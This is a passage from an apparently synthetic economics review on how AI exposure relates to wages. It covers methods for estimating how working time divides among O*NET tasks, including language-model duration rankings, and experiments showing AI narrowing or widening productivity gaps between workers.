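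Davis predicts wage growth using both an occupation's exposure to AI and the pay gap between its entry-level and experienced workers. At the median gap, where experienced workers earned 40% more, greater exposure made almost no difference to wage growth. Where there was no gap, an increase in exposure of one standard deviation was associated with wage growth 0.28 percentage points lower. In occupations with some of the largest gaps, the same increase was associated with growth about 0.2 points higher. Davis attributes this pattern to AI replacing textbook knowledge but complementing knowledge that comes from experience. The result is evidence that an exposure score alone is not enough to predict pay. But the pay gap is only a rough measure of knowledge gained from experience, since it may also reflect promotion rules or differences between employers.

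Pay gaps can widen even as gaps in performance on a task narrow. In *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, Chen and Meng (2026) model AI as adding the same amount to everyone's output on a task. If one person writes two reports a day and another writes four, and AI lets each write two more, the better worker's lead falls from 100% to 50%. But AI may also raise profits most at firms that already own valuable data and computing power, and those firms share some of the gain with their staff, so pay differences between employers grow. Chen and Meng also ran regressions on official occupational wages for 2019 to 2023. Their only purpose was to illustrate that such data cannot test their predictions about tasks.

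### Different outcomes in the same occupation

An occupation's average earnings can hide much of what happens to individual workers' earnings. Kogan and colleagues compared the text of breakthrough patents with descriptions of occupational tasks. They counted a technology as labor-saving if it resembled an occupation's routine tasks, and as labor-augmenting if it resembled the nonroutine ones. They examined average earnings by occupation and industry in census data, and the earnings of individual workers in US Social Security records from 1978 to 2016. The table shows what happened when exposure rose from the median to the 90th percentile.

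| Outcome | Labor-saving technology | Labor-augmenting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay in the occupation and industry, over ten years | −4.6% | +9.1% |
| Average earnings there, over ten years | −0.7% to −1.7% | No clear change |
| Earnings of people already working there, over five years | −2.2% to −2.9% | −1.0% to −1.7% |
| Earnings of newcomers relative to similar existing workers | No clear change | +2.4% to +4.1% |

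With labor-augmenting technology, average earnings in the occupation hardly changed, but existing workers lost and newcomers gained. The best-paid 5% of workers in their occupation and industry lost 4.6%, while those below the median lost essentially nothing. Kogan and colleagues suggest that the best-paid workers lost most because they had mastered the old technology and the new one required different skills. The result for newcomers is less certain, because it depends on a small matched sample and people choose which jobs to enter.

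Losses from labor-saving technology were about the same for high and low earners. This does not fit well with the rent model, in which firms automate the best-paid jobs first. However, Acemoglu and Restrepo tested that model on demographic groups, not occupations, so the two results do not directly conflict.

The average loss was also far from what a typical worker lost. Greater exposure to labor-saving technology raised workers' five-year chance of losing a job and having a large fall in earnings by 1.1 percentage points, from about 17%. Workers to whom this happened typically earned about 60% less than before, so this small increase accounts for roughly half of the average loss.

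These findings support the claim that a technology's effect on pay depends on which of an occupation's tasks it resembles. A single exposure score cannot support that claim. But Kogan and colleagues assign the same exposure to everyone in the same occupation and industry, so they cannot show whether the workers who lost most had spent more time on the affected tasks.

### The case for the occupation as the unit

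For some questions, pay for whole jobs is a better measure than task pay. Employers set a wage for the whole job, and part of it may not be payment for any particular task. Suppose two clerks do identical work on invoices, reconciliations and disputes, but one earns $24 an hour and the other earns $28 at a more profitable firm. The extra $4 is a rent from working at that firm, and any division of it among the three tasks would be arbitrary. If software takes over the invoices, the second clerk may keep the whole $4, or may lose the job and the $4 with it.

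Occupational wages also reflect the combined effect of lost tasks, freed time, new competitors and weaker bargaining power. This combined effect often matters most for policy. A college deciding whether to expand its bookkeeping course, or a government that funds retraining, can use an estimate of falling pay without knowing which task caused it.

Employers set pay for jobs, but this is a better argument for using data on individual jobs than data on occupations. An official occupation combines jobs at thousands of employers, and most of the variation in earnings is among people in the same occupation and industry. A policymaker who wants to help existing workers also needs to know what happened to those workers, which may be the opposite of what happened to newcomers.

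Occupational wages provide the weakest support for conclusions about tasks. To rank occupations by exposure, researchers must first judge which tasks AI can do and how much each one counts. If pay then falls in the exposed occupations, the result may help forecast pay in similar occupations that face the same technology. It is a poor guide to the effects of a later technology that automates different tasks, because two occupations with the same exposure score may lose very different parts of their work.

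## Estimates of how working time divides among tasks

An exposure score should weight each task by its share of working time, but O\*NET does not record these shares. Researchers therefore estimate them using other O\*NET data, language models, or both.

### What O\*NET asks workers

O\*NET's questionnaires list an occupation's tasks and ask workers whether each one is relevant to their job. If it is, they rate its importance from 1 to 5 and choose one of seven frequencies, which O\*NET's *Task Categories* lists as yearly or less, more than yearly, more than monthly, more than weekly, daily, several times daily, and hourly or more. The National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010) notes that these scales lack behavioral anchors, which are short examples of what each rating means. Two clerks who consider a task equally important may therefore rate it differently.

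O\*NET's *Task Ratings*, which covers 911 occupations, contains only the relevance, importance and frequency of tasks, and the underlying survey has no question about how long a task takes. A clerk who answers the phone several times a day and writes reports several times a day gives both tasks the same frequency rating, even if a call takes three minutes and a report takes an hour.

O\*NET also classifies tasks as core or supplemental. A task is core if at least 67% of workers consider it relevant and its average importance is at least 3. All other rated tasks are supplemental.

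### Substitutes for time

The simplest approach is to count every task equally, as Autor and Thompson did when they averaged expertise scores. Others weight tasks by importance, but this may change little. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), a study of which tasks AI could learn through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), reports a correlation of 0.9995 between occupation scores with and without importance weights. Importance ratings run from 1 to 5, so the most important task can count at most five times as much as the least important. In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues raise 2 to the power of the importance rating, so that a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 1, and multiply the result by relevance. They base this on the intuition that the five-point scale compresses a very wide range.

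Importance ratings do not measure how much time workers spend on a task, however the ratings are scaled. Barbers rate both cutting hair and sterilizing instruments as important, but they probably spend far longer cutting hair. A professor may spend hours on emails that matter little to the job.

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) use the best-known scheme, which gives core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. They count a task as exposed if a language model, alone or with additional software, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. They acknowledge that their analysis would be largely invalid if a list of tasks does not represent how people in an occupation work.

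*Towards the Terminator Economy* (2024) weights each task by multiplying its ratings for relevance, importance and frequency. The frequency scale runs from 1 to 7, so an hourly task counts seven times as much as a yearly one, although it happens about two thousand times as often.

Another approach is to ask a language model for the shares directly. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) gave Claude each occupation's task list, asked how many hours a week a typical worker spends on each task, and rescaled the answers to add up to one. Claude estimated, for example, that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code and 15% analyzing and rewriting programs. Freund and Mann also got their task shares from a language model, but for 38 broad categories of tasks.

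Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude's estimates of how long tasks take, but not its estimates of weekly shares. For 1,000 software tasks with tracked completion times, the rank correlation between Claude's estimates and the actual times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. Estimating how long one software fix takes is a different problem from estimating how a programmer's week divides among fixes, meetings and documentation, and Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that they lack real-world data to validate the weekly estimates.

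### Counting how often tasks occur

Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, rely on frequency alone. They first combine the relevance and frequency answers to find what fraction of an occupation's workers do a task never, yearly, daily and so on. They then convert each answer into a number of occurrences per year:

| Answer | Occurrences per year |
|---|---|
| Never (task not relevant) | 0 |
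| Yearly or less | 1 |
| More than yearly | 4 |
| More than monthly | 24 |
| More than weekly | 104 |
| Daily | 260 |
| Several times daily | 780 |
| Hourly or more | 2,080 |

A task's annual count is the average number of times workers do it in a year. If three-quarters of clerks match invoices hourly and the rest never do, the count is 1,560.

The true time share of task k is

s_k = c_k d_k / (c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ)

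where c is the annual count and d is how long the task takes each time. Because O\*NET has no information on d, Bouquet and Sheffi set it to the same value for every task. The share is then the task's count divided by the total count for the occupation.

The choice of weights can matter a great deal. Suppose an occupation has three tasks, all relevant to every worker. Workers match invoices hourly and rate this task 4 for importance, settle disputes several times a day and rate this 2.5, and reconcile accounts daily and rate this 4.5.

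| Weighting scheme | Matching | Disputes | Reconciling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Importance | 36% | 23% | 41% |
| 2 to the power of importance | 36% | 13% | 51% |
| Core tasks count double | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Importance × frequency on a scale of 1 to 7 | 43% | 23% | 34% |
| Annual counts | 67% | 25% | 8% |

If software could match invoices but do nothing else, the occupation's exposure would be anywhere from 33% to 67%.

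Using annual counts as weights, Bouquet and Sheffi estimate that an occupation's top three tasks account for about 31% of its labor input on average, and the top task alone accounts for 12%. The median occupation in their data has 19 tasks, so three tasks would account for only 16% if labor were divided equally.

They also estimate how much of the economy's work is exposed to AI, using exposure ratings from Eloundou and colleagues and data that cover about 65% of US labor input. Tasks that a language model could speed up only with additional software make up 42% of full-time-equivalent employment but 51% of the wage bill. Tasks that a chatbot could speed up on its own make up 15% of both employment and the wage bill.

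Bouquet and Sheffi calculate these wage-bill figures by dividing each occupation's wage bill in proportion to its task shares. This gives every task in an occupation the same hourly pay, so the figures contain no information about task pay, and Bouquet and Sheffi warn against reading them as a premium for particular tasks. If a clerk earns $24 an hour overall but spends 40% of the week matching invoices at $18 an hour, the method would attribute $9.60 of each hour's wage to matching, when the true amount is $7.20. The gap between 42% and 51% arises because workers in better-paid occupations spend more of their time on tasks that AI could speed up with additional software.

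The method's main weakness is that it assumes all tasks take the same amount of time each time they are done. Farm labor contractors, for example, supervise workers about 471 times a year and direct or transport them to work sites about 116 times, so the method estimates that supervision takes 24% of their time and transport 6%. If each trip took three times as long as each of the other tasks, transport's share would be 16%.

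Bouquet and Sheffi tested the assumption by supposing that nonroutine tasks take longer than routine ones. When nonroutine tasks took twice as long, the original shares still explained 86% of the variation in the new ones, and when they took five times as long, 56%. They argue that frequency dominates because it varies by a factor of 2,080, while durations rarely differ by more than a factor of ten. But their test lengthens all nonroutine tasks by the same factor, so it would miss a tendency for rare tasks of either kind, such as closing the annual accounts, to take longest.

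Bouquet and Sheffi also check their time shares against wages. After adjusting for workers' characteristics and how routine the work is, they find that occupations pay about 6% more for each standard deviation in how concentrated their time is in a few tasks. The relationship turned negative when they used importance or relevance weights instead, which they take as evidence that their shares measure time better. This seems weak support, since they also say that theory does not predict whether concentration should raise or lower pay. But it does show that the choice of weights can reverse the sign of a result about wages.

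### Adding how long tasks take

In *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimate how often workers do each task and how long it takes. They first asked a language model for the length of each task, but combined with O\*NET's frequencies, its answers implied more hours than people work. They therefore asked the model only to compare tasks, and used the length of the working day to convert the comparisons into hours.

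Their method first converts task frequencies into occurrences per day. Hourly tasks count as seven, tasks done several times a day as two, and daily tasks as one. Less frequent tasks count as fractions that depend on how many hours and weeks people in the occupation work.

A language model, GPT-5.2, then compares every pair of tasks in an occupation and picks the task that takes longer to do once. For example, a haircut takes a barber longer than a phone call. The researchers discard pairs that the model rates as equal or leaves undecided, and those where it gives its answer a probability below 70%. They combine the remaining comparisons into a ranking with the Copeland method, a voting rule that ranks options by how many pairwise comparisons they win.

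Finally, they solve a linear program, which finds the best values of a set of quantities subject to limits on them. If f is how many times a day a task occurs and t is how many hours it takes each time, the program chooses the durations that

maximize t(longest) − t(shortest)

subject to f₁t₁ + f₂t₂ + … + fₙtₙ = 7

The total is seven hours instead of eight to allow for breaks and activities that O\*NET does not list. Each task must also take longer than the next one in the ranking by at least a fixed margin, and no duration can be negative. The researchers maximize the gap because they assume that the longest and shortest tasks in most occupations differ widely.

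Take the same three tasks again. Matching occurs seven times a day, disputes twice and reconciling once, so

7t(matching) + 2t(disputes) + t(reconciling) = 7

If the language model ranks reconciling as the longest task and matching as the shortest, and the margin is 30 minutes, the program assigns no time to matching, 30 minutes to each dispute and six hours to reconciling. An hourly task that takes no time is absurd, but the result follows from the objective, because moving minutes from the shortest task to the longest widens the gap between them. A zero for one task would matter less in an occupation with 20 tasks.

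Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried an alternative objective that makes the time shares as even as possible. In the example, this gives each task a third of the day. The difference between the two objectives shrinks if the margin is wider:

| Margin and objective | Matching | Disputes | Reconciling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, widest gap | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| 30 minutes, most even shares | 33% | 33% | 33% |
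| 90 minutes, widest gap | 0% | 43% | 57% |
| 90 minutes, most even shares | 10% | 46% | 44% |

With a margin of more than 105 minutes, the tasks would no longer fit into seven hours. In such cases the researchers drop the ranking requirements one task at a time, starting with the shortest task, until a solution exists. They had to do this for 64% of occupations. They report that the choice of objective has little effect on their results, because few solutions remain by that point. But this also means that the shares depend heavily on the margin, and O\*NET's data provide no basis for choosing its width.

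### Checks on the estimates

The researchers asked 52 full-time human resources managers, lawyers, secretaries, software developers and customer service representatives to compare how long the tasks in their own occupations take. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Its value for the method's ranking and the workers' combined ranking ranged from 0.50 for customer service representatives to 0.66 for human resources managers. If there are no ties, the two rankings put about 75% to 83% of task pairs in the same order. The correlation was statistically significant for every occupation except customer service representatives.

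Individual workers agreed with the combined ranking about as well as the method did, with average correlations of 0.46 to 0.67. This is reasonably good evidence that a language model can rank office tasks by duration. The check does not test the time shares, since two people can agree that reconciling takes longer than settling a dispute but disagree about whether it takes one hour or six. It also left out manual occupations.

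To see how tightly the constraints determine the shares, the researchers searched for other solutions that met them. The most different one they found was 1.5 hours away on average, on a measure that combines the differences across all tasks. That is equivalent to moving a little over an hour a day from one task to another. In at least one occupation, the distance was about six hours. The researchers call the range of solutions small but also "non-negligible", and the second description seems fairer for a seven-hour day.

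The shares have a rank correlation of 0.55 with those of Tamkin and McCrory. This correlation is weaker support than it appears, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the 70% probability cutoff partly to maximize it. Both sets of estimates also rely on language models, so both may contain similar errors about how people spend their workday.

These results also conflict with Bouquet and Sheffi's argument that a task's share of working time depends mainly on its frequency. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their ranking of tasks by time with a ranking by frequency in each of 876 occupations. The two rankings were significantly correlated in only 131 occupations, where the average correlation was negative (−0.32). Whether a task was core or supplemental explained only 1.3% of the variation in estimated time.

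Neither study compares its shares with records of how workers spend their time, so it is hard to tell which method is more accurate. Many tasks clearly take different amounts of time, so adding information about duration should in principle improve the estimates. But a ranking contains much less information than a measurement, and the linear program fills in the rest with assumptions.

### Effects on exposure scores

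Weighting tasks by their share of working time lowers measured exposure in most occupations but raises it in the most exposed ones. The table uses updated versions of the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.

| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed (core tasks count double) | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Accounting clerks | 76% | 80% |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 78% |
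| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |
| Judicial law clerks | 39% | 91% |

Massage therapists have several exposed tasks, such as keeping treatment records and planning treatments, but these take up little of the day. Actuaries have many unexposed tasks, such as negotiating terms and testifying before public agencies, but they seem to spend most of their time on analysis and calculation.

Eleven occupations leave the list of the 25 most exposed. Nine of them are clerical or customer service occupations, and their replacements include statisticians, economists and computer programmers. Accounting clerks leave the list even though their score rises, because other occupations' scores rise more. A government that used the list to decide where to offer retraining would therefore drop accounting clerks without any evidence that their work is less exposed than it had thought.

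Errors in the shares could account for part of the change. Suppose an occupation has ten tasks, five of them exposed. Its score is 50% if all tasks count equally. If an estimate wrongly gives one task 60% of the time and the others share the rest equally, the score becomes 78% if that task is exposed and 22% if it is not. Errors like this move some occupations toward the top of the ranking and others toward the bottom, so a wider spread of scores is not in itself evidence that the shares are more accurate. The examples of massage therapists and actuaries are more convincing evidence because they fit what is generally known about those jobs.

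Better estimates of time shares also do not determine which tasks count as exposed. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) combined Bouquet and Sheffi's shares with new exposure ratings by seven language models. The largest difference from the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues came from how much credit to give tasks that AI could speed up only with software that does not yet exist. Both studies give half credit by convention. If an occupation spends 20% of its time on directly exposed tasks and 40% on tasks that need such software, its exposure is 20% with no credit, 40% with half credit and 60% with full credit. Mouchel and colleagues think that data cannot determine how much credit to give.

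Time shares also change as people adopt the technology. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues told the language model to assume that workers had no generative AI. If AI halves the time needed for a task that took 40% of the week, and nothing else changes, the task then takes 25% of the total time needed for the same work. Using the old share would overstate the remaining gain from speeding up the task further.

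### Averages for whole occupations

Time shares can replace the wide bounds on exposure that result from knowing nothing about how long tasks take. They are much less useful for explaining wage dispersion within an occupation, because every worker in it gets the same shares. For example, an analysis that applies one set of shares to all 1.5 million accounting clerks cannot attribute any of their wage dispersion to differences in how they divide their time, even if those differences matter in reality. The shares also contain no information on task pay.

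The standard errors that Bouquet and Sheffi report with their shares do not supply this missing information. For farm labor contractors, the 24% share for supervision has a standard error of 5.4 percentage points, which measures uncertainty about the average contractor, not differences between contractors. A larger survey would reduce the standard error even if contractors' weeks differed just as much.

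O\*NET gives some information about variation by reporting the percentage of workers who chose each frequency, but it reports each task separately. Suppose that half of all clerks match invoices hourly and the other half never do, and that the same is true of reconciling accounts. Half the clerks might do both tasks and the rest neither, or half might only match and the other half only reconcile. The published percentages would be the same in both cases. If matching pays $18 an hour and reconciling pays $28, clerks who split their time evenly between the two earn $23, while specialists earn either $18 or $28. Distinguishing the two cases requires each worker's answers to all the questions, as in surveys that record the tasks of individual workers.

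Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues considered asking workers how they divide their time among tasks, but decided against it because they expected to be unable to separate real differences between workers from errors in the workers' estimates. Those differences are a nuisance when calculating an average exposure score, but a study of wage dispersion would need to measure them.

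## Experiments that measure workers on a single task

Experiments record how much different people produce when they do the same task, which wage surveys and task surveys do not. Researchers set a task, give some participants a tool, withhold it from others and measure each person's output. Both the measurements and the theory are then at the level of the task, and researchers don't have to guess how participants divide their time.

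These experiments usually measure productivity rather than pay. They also hold the job and the workforce fixed, so they cannot show whether an employer would hire fewer people or whether new workers would enter the occupation.

### Narrower gaps

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as a software company introduced an assistant that suggested replies during chats. The assistant used a GPT model from 2020 or 2021. Agents gained access at different times, so the researchers could compare agents with and without it in the same month. The company assigned access at random only in a pilot with about 50 workers, so the rest of the rollout was a natural experiment.

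With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before and the quality of their work fell slightly. This may be because the developers trained the assistant partly on chats by top performers, which spread their methods to the other agents.

That model is now several generations old, but a more recent experiment also found a narrower gap. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina the same business problem in late 2025. Participants had to work out from several documents what had gone wrong and write a reply to their boss. Some had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. People with more education outscored people with less by 0.548 standard deviations without the assistant and by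 0.139 with it. The gap shrank because the less educated group gained 1.242 standard deviations from the assistant and the more educated group gained 0.834.

When Cruces and colleagues took the AI assistant away, part of the gap between more and less educated people returned. Among people who had used the assistant, the less educated scored 0.2 standard deviations lower on follow-up questions about the same problem. The assistant had therefore narrowed the gap in what people could produce with it more than the gap in what they could do alone.

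Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, varied the quality of the tool by giving professional translators one of 13 language models. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model saved slower translators about 90 seconds per text (reported as 21.1%) and faster ones about 21 seconds (4.9%). Both percentages appear to be based on the same average time, so the gap between them would be smaller if each group's savings were compared with its own average. The analysis fits one straight line per group, so it would not show a gap between the groups that narrowed with weaker models and widened with stronger ones.

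### Wider gaps

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found the opposite pattern among 640 small-business owners in Kenya. In the 2023 trial, half could ask a GPT-4 adviser for help over WhatsApp, and the other half received a standard business guide. Access to the adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been performing below the median did almost 10% worse with it, and those above the median did about 15% better. The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain, whose confidence interval includes zero.

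In 2024 the researchers thought that weaker owners had asked about harder problems. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, they instead conclude that weaker and stronger owners received similar advice but acted on different parts of it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, their summary for a general audience in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives examples. Weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and advertising more, while one of the stronger owners, who ran a cybercafe, began renting out gaming accessories.

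This experiment fits the theory less well than the others because running a business involves many tasks. However, its outcome, profit, is closer to pay, since the owner can take it home.

Some evidence also points to wider gaps on a narrow task. In *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors*, LeCompte reports that AI summaries of companies' earnings calls improved forecasts by 18% for sophisticated investors and 7% for others, although each group received summaries suited to its own level. Results can conflict even within one occupation. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments in which less experienced software developers gained more from AI, and a study of over 160,000 developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones.

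### Why the same kind of tool can do both

Benzell and Myers developed their model of delegation in *Automation Experiments and Inequality* to explain such conflicts. Their October 2025 version lists ten studies of generative AI, seven that found narrower gaps and three that found wider ones. With two equally important tasks, a worker's output is

Y = √(L₁ × L₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are the worker's skills at each task. Everyone puts a fixed amount of effort into each, so nobody moves freed time to other work, as the clerk in Gans and Goldfarb's model does. If a tool can do task 1 with skill A, workers delegate the task whenever the tool is better at it than they are, and output becomes

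Y = √(max(L₁, A) × L₂)

Suppose one clerk is better than a colleague at both matching invoices (a skill of 9 versus 4) and settling disputes (16 versus 9). The table shows each clerk's output as invoice-matching software improves.

| Software's skill at matching | First clerk's output | Second clerk's output | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 12 | 6 | 6 | 2.00 |
| 6.25 | 12 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 1.60 |
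| 9 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 16 | 16 | 12 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 36 | 24 | 18 | 6 | 1.33 |
| 49 | 28 | 21 | 7 | 1.33 |

At first only the second clerk uses the software, and the difference shrinks. Once the software's skill passes 9, both clerks use it and match invoices equally well. The first clerk is still better at disputes, and that advantage is worth more when it applies to more matched invoices. The difference therefore grows again and eventually exceeds its original size.

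The ratio, however, falls to 1.33 and stays there. If pay followed output, wage dispersion would fall and then rise when measured by the standard deviation, but would fall and then level off when measured by the variance of log wages.

For the difference between the clerks to widen again, the tasks must also complement each other. Benzell and Myers analyze a more general formula in which one task can substitute for the other more easily. In the extreme case, where output is the simple average of the two skills, the difference between these clerks would fall from 6 to 3.5 and stay there however much the software improved.

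### Skill correlation across tasks

In that office, one clerk is better at both tasks. A second office could have the same four skill levels in a different arrangement, with one clerk at 9 on both tasks and the other at 4 on matching and 16 on disputes. They would produce 9 and 8. If both offices got a tool that settles disputes with a skill of 16, one clerk in each office would produce 12 and the other 8. The difference in output would fall from 6 to 4 in the first office and rise from 1 to 4 in the second. The two offices have the same average and spread of skill at each task, so data on each task separately could not predict the different results.

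Benzell and Myers suggest that most experiments have found narrower gaps between workers because cognitive skills tend to go together and the tools were better than the weakest workers but worse than the best. If so, the gaps could widen again as AI improves, and results from the AI models of 2020 or 2023 are a poor guide to the effects of current ones. In the two-task model, the gap disappears when tools surpass everyone at both tasks, but only because the model has no other tasks at which people could differ.

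The assumption that workers delegate only when it helps looks doubtful. If they did, access to a tool could not hurt anyone, yet it hurt the weaker businesses in Kenya. The best customer-support agents followed the assistant's suggestions more often over time, even though the quality of their chats fell slightly. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), the second experiment with that title, tested 13 models with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. The models' own work improved with computing power, but the quality of what people produced with them did not. Skill at judging the tool's output may therefore matter as much as skill at the task itself.

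Evidence on skill correlations is mostly about broad abilities. Using a US survey, Benzell and Myers calculated a correlation of 0.61 between the math and verbal scores of 1,618 workers on the SAT, a college admissions test. The correlation was about 0.3 to 0.5 in some fields, such as legal services, and almost 0.8 in others, such as food preparation. It was not negative in any industry or occupation they examined. Other studies they cite found correlations of −0.4 to −0.6 between social and manual skills. A test taken before college is only loosely related to the tasks of a particular job, so these figures do not show whether clerks who match invoices quickly are also good at handling disputes.

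### Sorting into firms

Skills that are correlated in the population may not be correlated within a firm. Benzell and Myers show this with a model in which a firm's output is its workers' outputs multiplied together, so one weak worker reduces the value of everyone else's work. Suppose two workers each produce 6 and two others each produce 20. If each firm hires two equally productive workers, the firms produce 36 and 400, or 436 in total. If each firm hires one of each type, they produce 120 each, or 240 in total. Competition for workers therefore leads equally productive people to work at the same firm.

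If everyone in a firm has the same output, anyone who is better than a colleague at one task must be worse at the other. Suppose that in the weaker firm, one clerk has a matching skill of 4 and a dispute skill of 9, and the other has 9 and 4. In the stronger firm, one clerk has 16 and 25, and the other has 25 and 16. The correlation between the two skills is then 0.57 across all four clerks but −1 within each firm.

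With many workers per firm and skills that follow a log-normal distribution, the correlation within a firm is

r_firm = −exp(−σ²(1 − r_pop)/2)

where r_pop is the correlation between log skills in the population and σ² is the variance of log skill at each task. If r_pop is 0.6 and σ² is 0.25, r_firm is about −0.95. It is negative for any values of r_pop and σ².

An experiment's result can therefore depend on which workers it includes. If all four clerks get matching software with a skill of 9, only the clerk with a skill of 4 will use it, and that clerk's output will rise from 6 to 9. This creates an output gap within the weaker firm, where there was none before, but reduces the standard deviation across all four clerks from 7 to about 6.3.

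Real firms do not sort workers this precisely. If they did, every agent at the customer-support company would have been equally productive before the company introduced the assistant, and there would have been no gap to narrow. Benzell and Myers note that if workers joined firms at random, the correlation within firms would match the one in the population. Most firms probably fall between these two cases, so even the sign of the correlation within them is uncertain. Benzell and Myers recommend that future experiments measure it, for example by testing each participant on every task before introducing the tool.

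### From output on a task to wages in an occupation

Suppose an experiment finds that AI closes three-quarters of the gap in output between two clerks matching invoices, and assume that pay for each task is proportional to output. One clerk used to earn $30 for an hour of matching and the other $20, so the gap in pay for that hour falls from $10 to $2.50. If matching takes up 10% of their week, this changes the difference between their overall hourly wages by only 75 cents. If it takes up 40%, the change is $3.

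Whether that $3 narrows or widens the wage gap depends on the rest of the job. If the better matcher also earns $5 an hour more for the other 60% of the week, the gap falls from $7 to $4. If the better matcher earns $5 an hour less for that part, a $1 lead becomes a $2 deficit, so the gap doubles. The $2.50 may also be out of date once the next model arrives, because a tool that outperforms the better matcher affects both clerks.

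Colleagues may not all do the task that an experiment measures. In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger gives the example of a law firm where first-year associates draft memos and partners manage clients. An experiment that asked both groups to draft memos might find that AI helps associates catch up, but the firm might still respond to AI by hiring fewer of them. Lichtinger cites research with Hosseini in which junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, compared with other firms, while senior employment hardly changed.

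Finally, pay may not rise with output. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond had no data on individual pay, but managers told them that performance bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's earnings. If bonuses rose in proportion to productivity, which increased by 36% for the least skilled agents, those agents would earn 7% to 14% more. They might gain nothing, however, if the company also raised its performance targets.

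Even when experiments report earnings, those earnings mostly reflect a payment rule the researchers chose. In Merali's second experiment, AI raised grades by 18% but earnings per minute by 146%, because participants received a fixed fee per task and twice as much for good work. At an hourly wage, they would have earned nothing extra. Cruces and colleagues ranked participants only against others with the same education and the same access to AI. The top third of each group received full performance pay, the middle third received half and the bottom third received none. Average performance pay was therefore the same for both education groups, with or without AI, however much AI changed the gap in their output.

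## Records of what individual workers do and are paid

Experiments measure how well people do one task, but not how much of their usual week it takes up or what they earn. Several other sources record some of this information for individual workers, so researchers can check whether people in the same occupation do different work and whether those differences help explain differences in pay.

### Tasks and wages in US surveys

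In *Putting Tasks to the Test*, Autor and Handel (2013) analyzed a representative survey of 1,333 US workers in 241 occupations. Respondents estimated how much of the day they spent on physical work, on short repetitive tasks and on managing others, choosing answers such as "almost all" or "less than half". They also reported how often they used math of at least high school level, how often they solved problems that took 30 minutes or more, and the typical length of the documents they had to read. Autor and Handel combined each person's answers into abstract, routine and manual scores.

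These scores describe broad types of activity rather than separate tasks, so matching invoices and entering addresses would both count as repetitive. The routine score also rises if a worker has no face-to-face contact with customers, suppliers or trainees, so a cashier would score lower than someone who does equally repetitive work alone.

Occupation accounted for 53% of the variation in abstract scores, 48% in routine scores and 62% in manual scores. The rest was variation within occupations. Occupation's share is inflated because there were 241 occupations, many with only a few respondents, so occupation would seem to account for about 18% of the variation even if people had answered at random. Mistakes in people's answers lower its share because they look like real differences between colleagues.

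Some differences within occupations are clearly not random. People interviewed in Spanish scored 0.61 standard deviations lower on abstract tasks than otherwise similar workers in the same occupation, and workers with postgraduate education scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than high school graduates.

Within an occupation, pay also varied with the tasks workers did. Workers with a manual score one standard deviation higher earned about 14% less, and workers with an abstract score one standard deviation higher earned about 7% more. Routine scores had no clear link with pay. The links with manual and abstract scores remained after Autor and Handel controlled for education, experience and demographic characteristics.

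The three task scores explain only a small part of wage variation within occupations. Occupation alone explained 61% of the variation in log wages, and adding the scores raised this to 64%, so the scores account for about 8% of the variation that occupation left unexplained. About 3,600 workers in each of two US government panels, the National Longitudinal Surveys of Youth, later answered seven similar questions. Their answers explained 12% of wage variation within occupations for workers in their fifties and 7% for workers in their thirties.

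These percentages could understate the importance of tasks, because a handful of broad questions will miss most of the differences in what two clerks do in a week, and errors in reported wages weaken the relationship further. But the percentages could also be too high, because capable people may get both more abstract work and higher pay for reasons unrelated to their tasks.

Autor and Handel stress that estimates like theirs do not measure the prices of tasks. If a worker divides the week between tasks A and B, moving an hour from B to A changes weekly earnings by the difference between the two rates of pay. The lower wages of people who do more physical work may therefore show only that physical work pays less than the other work they would be doing.

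Comparisons can mislead even more if the same skill earns different pay in different occupations, as in Autor and Handel's model. Physical work could raise pay in every occupation and still seem to lower it in a comparison of all workers, if it pays best in occupations where analytical work pays worst.

The model has the testable implication that the returns to all tasks cannot rise together across occupations, because an occupation that paid less for every task would lose all its workers. Autor and Handel found qualified support for the model but describe their tests as exploratory. To estimate separate returns for each occupation, they needed at least five respondents in each, which left only 928 workers.

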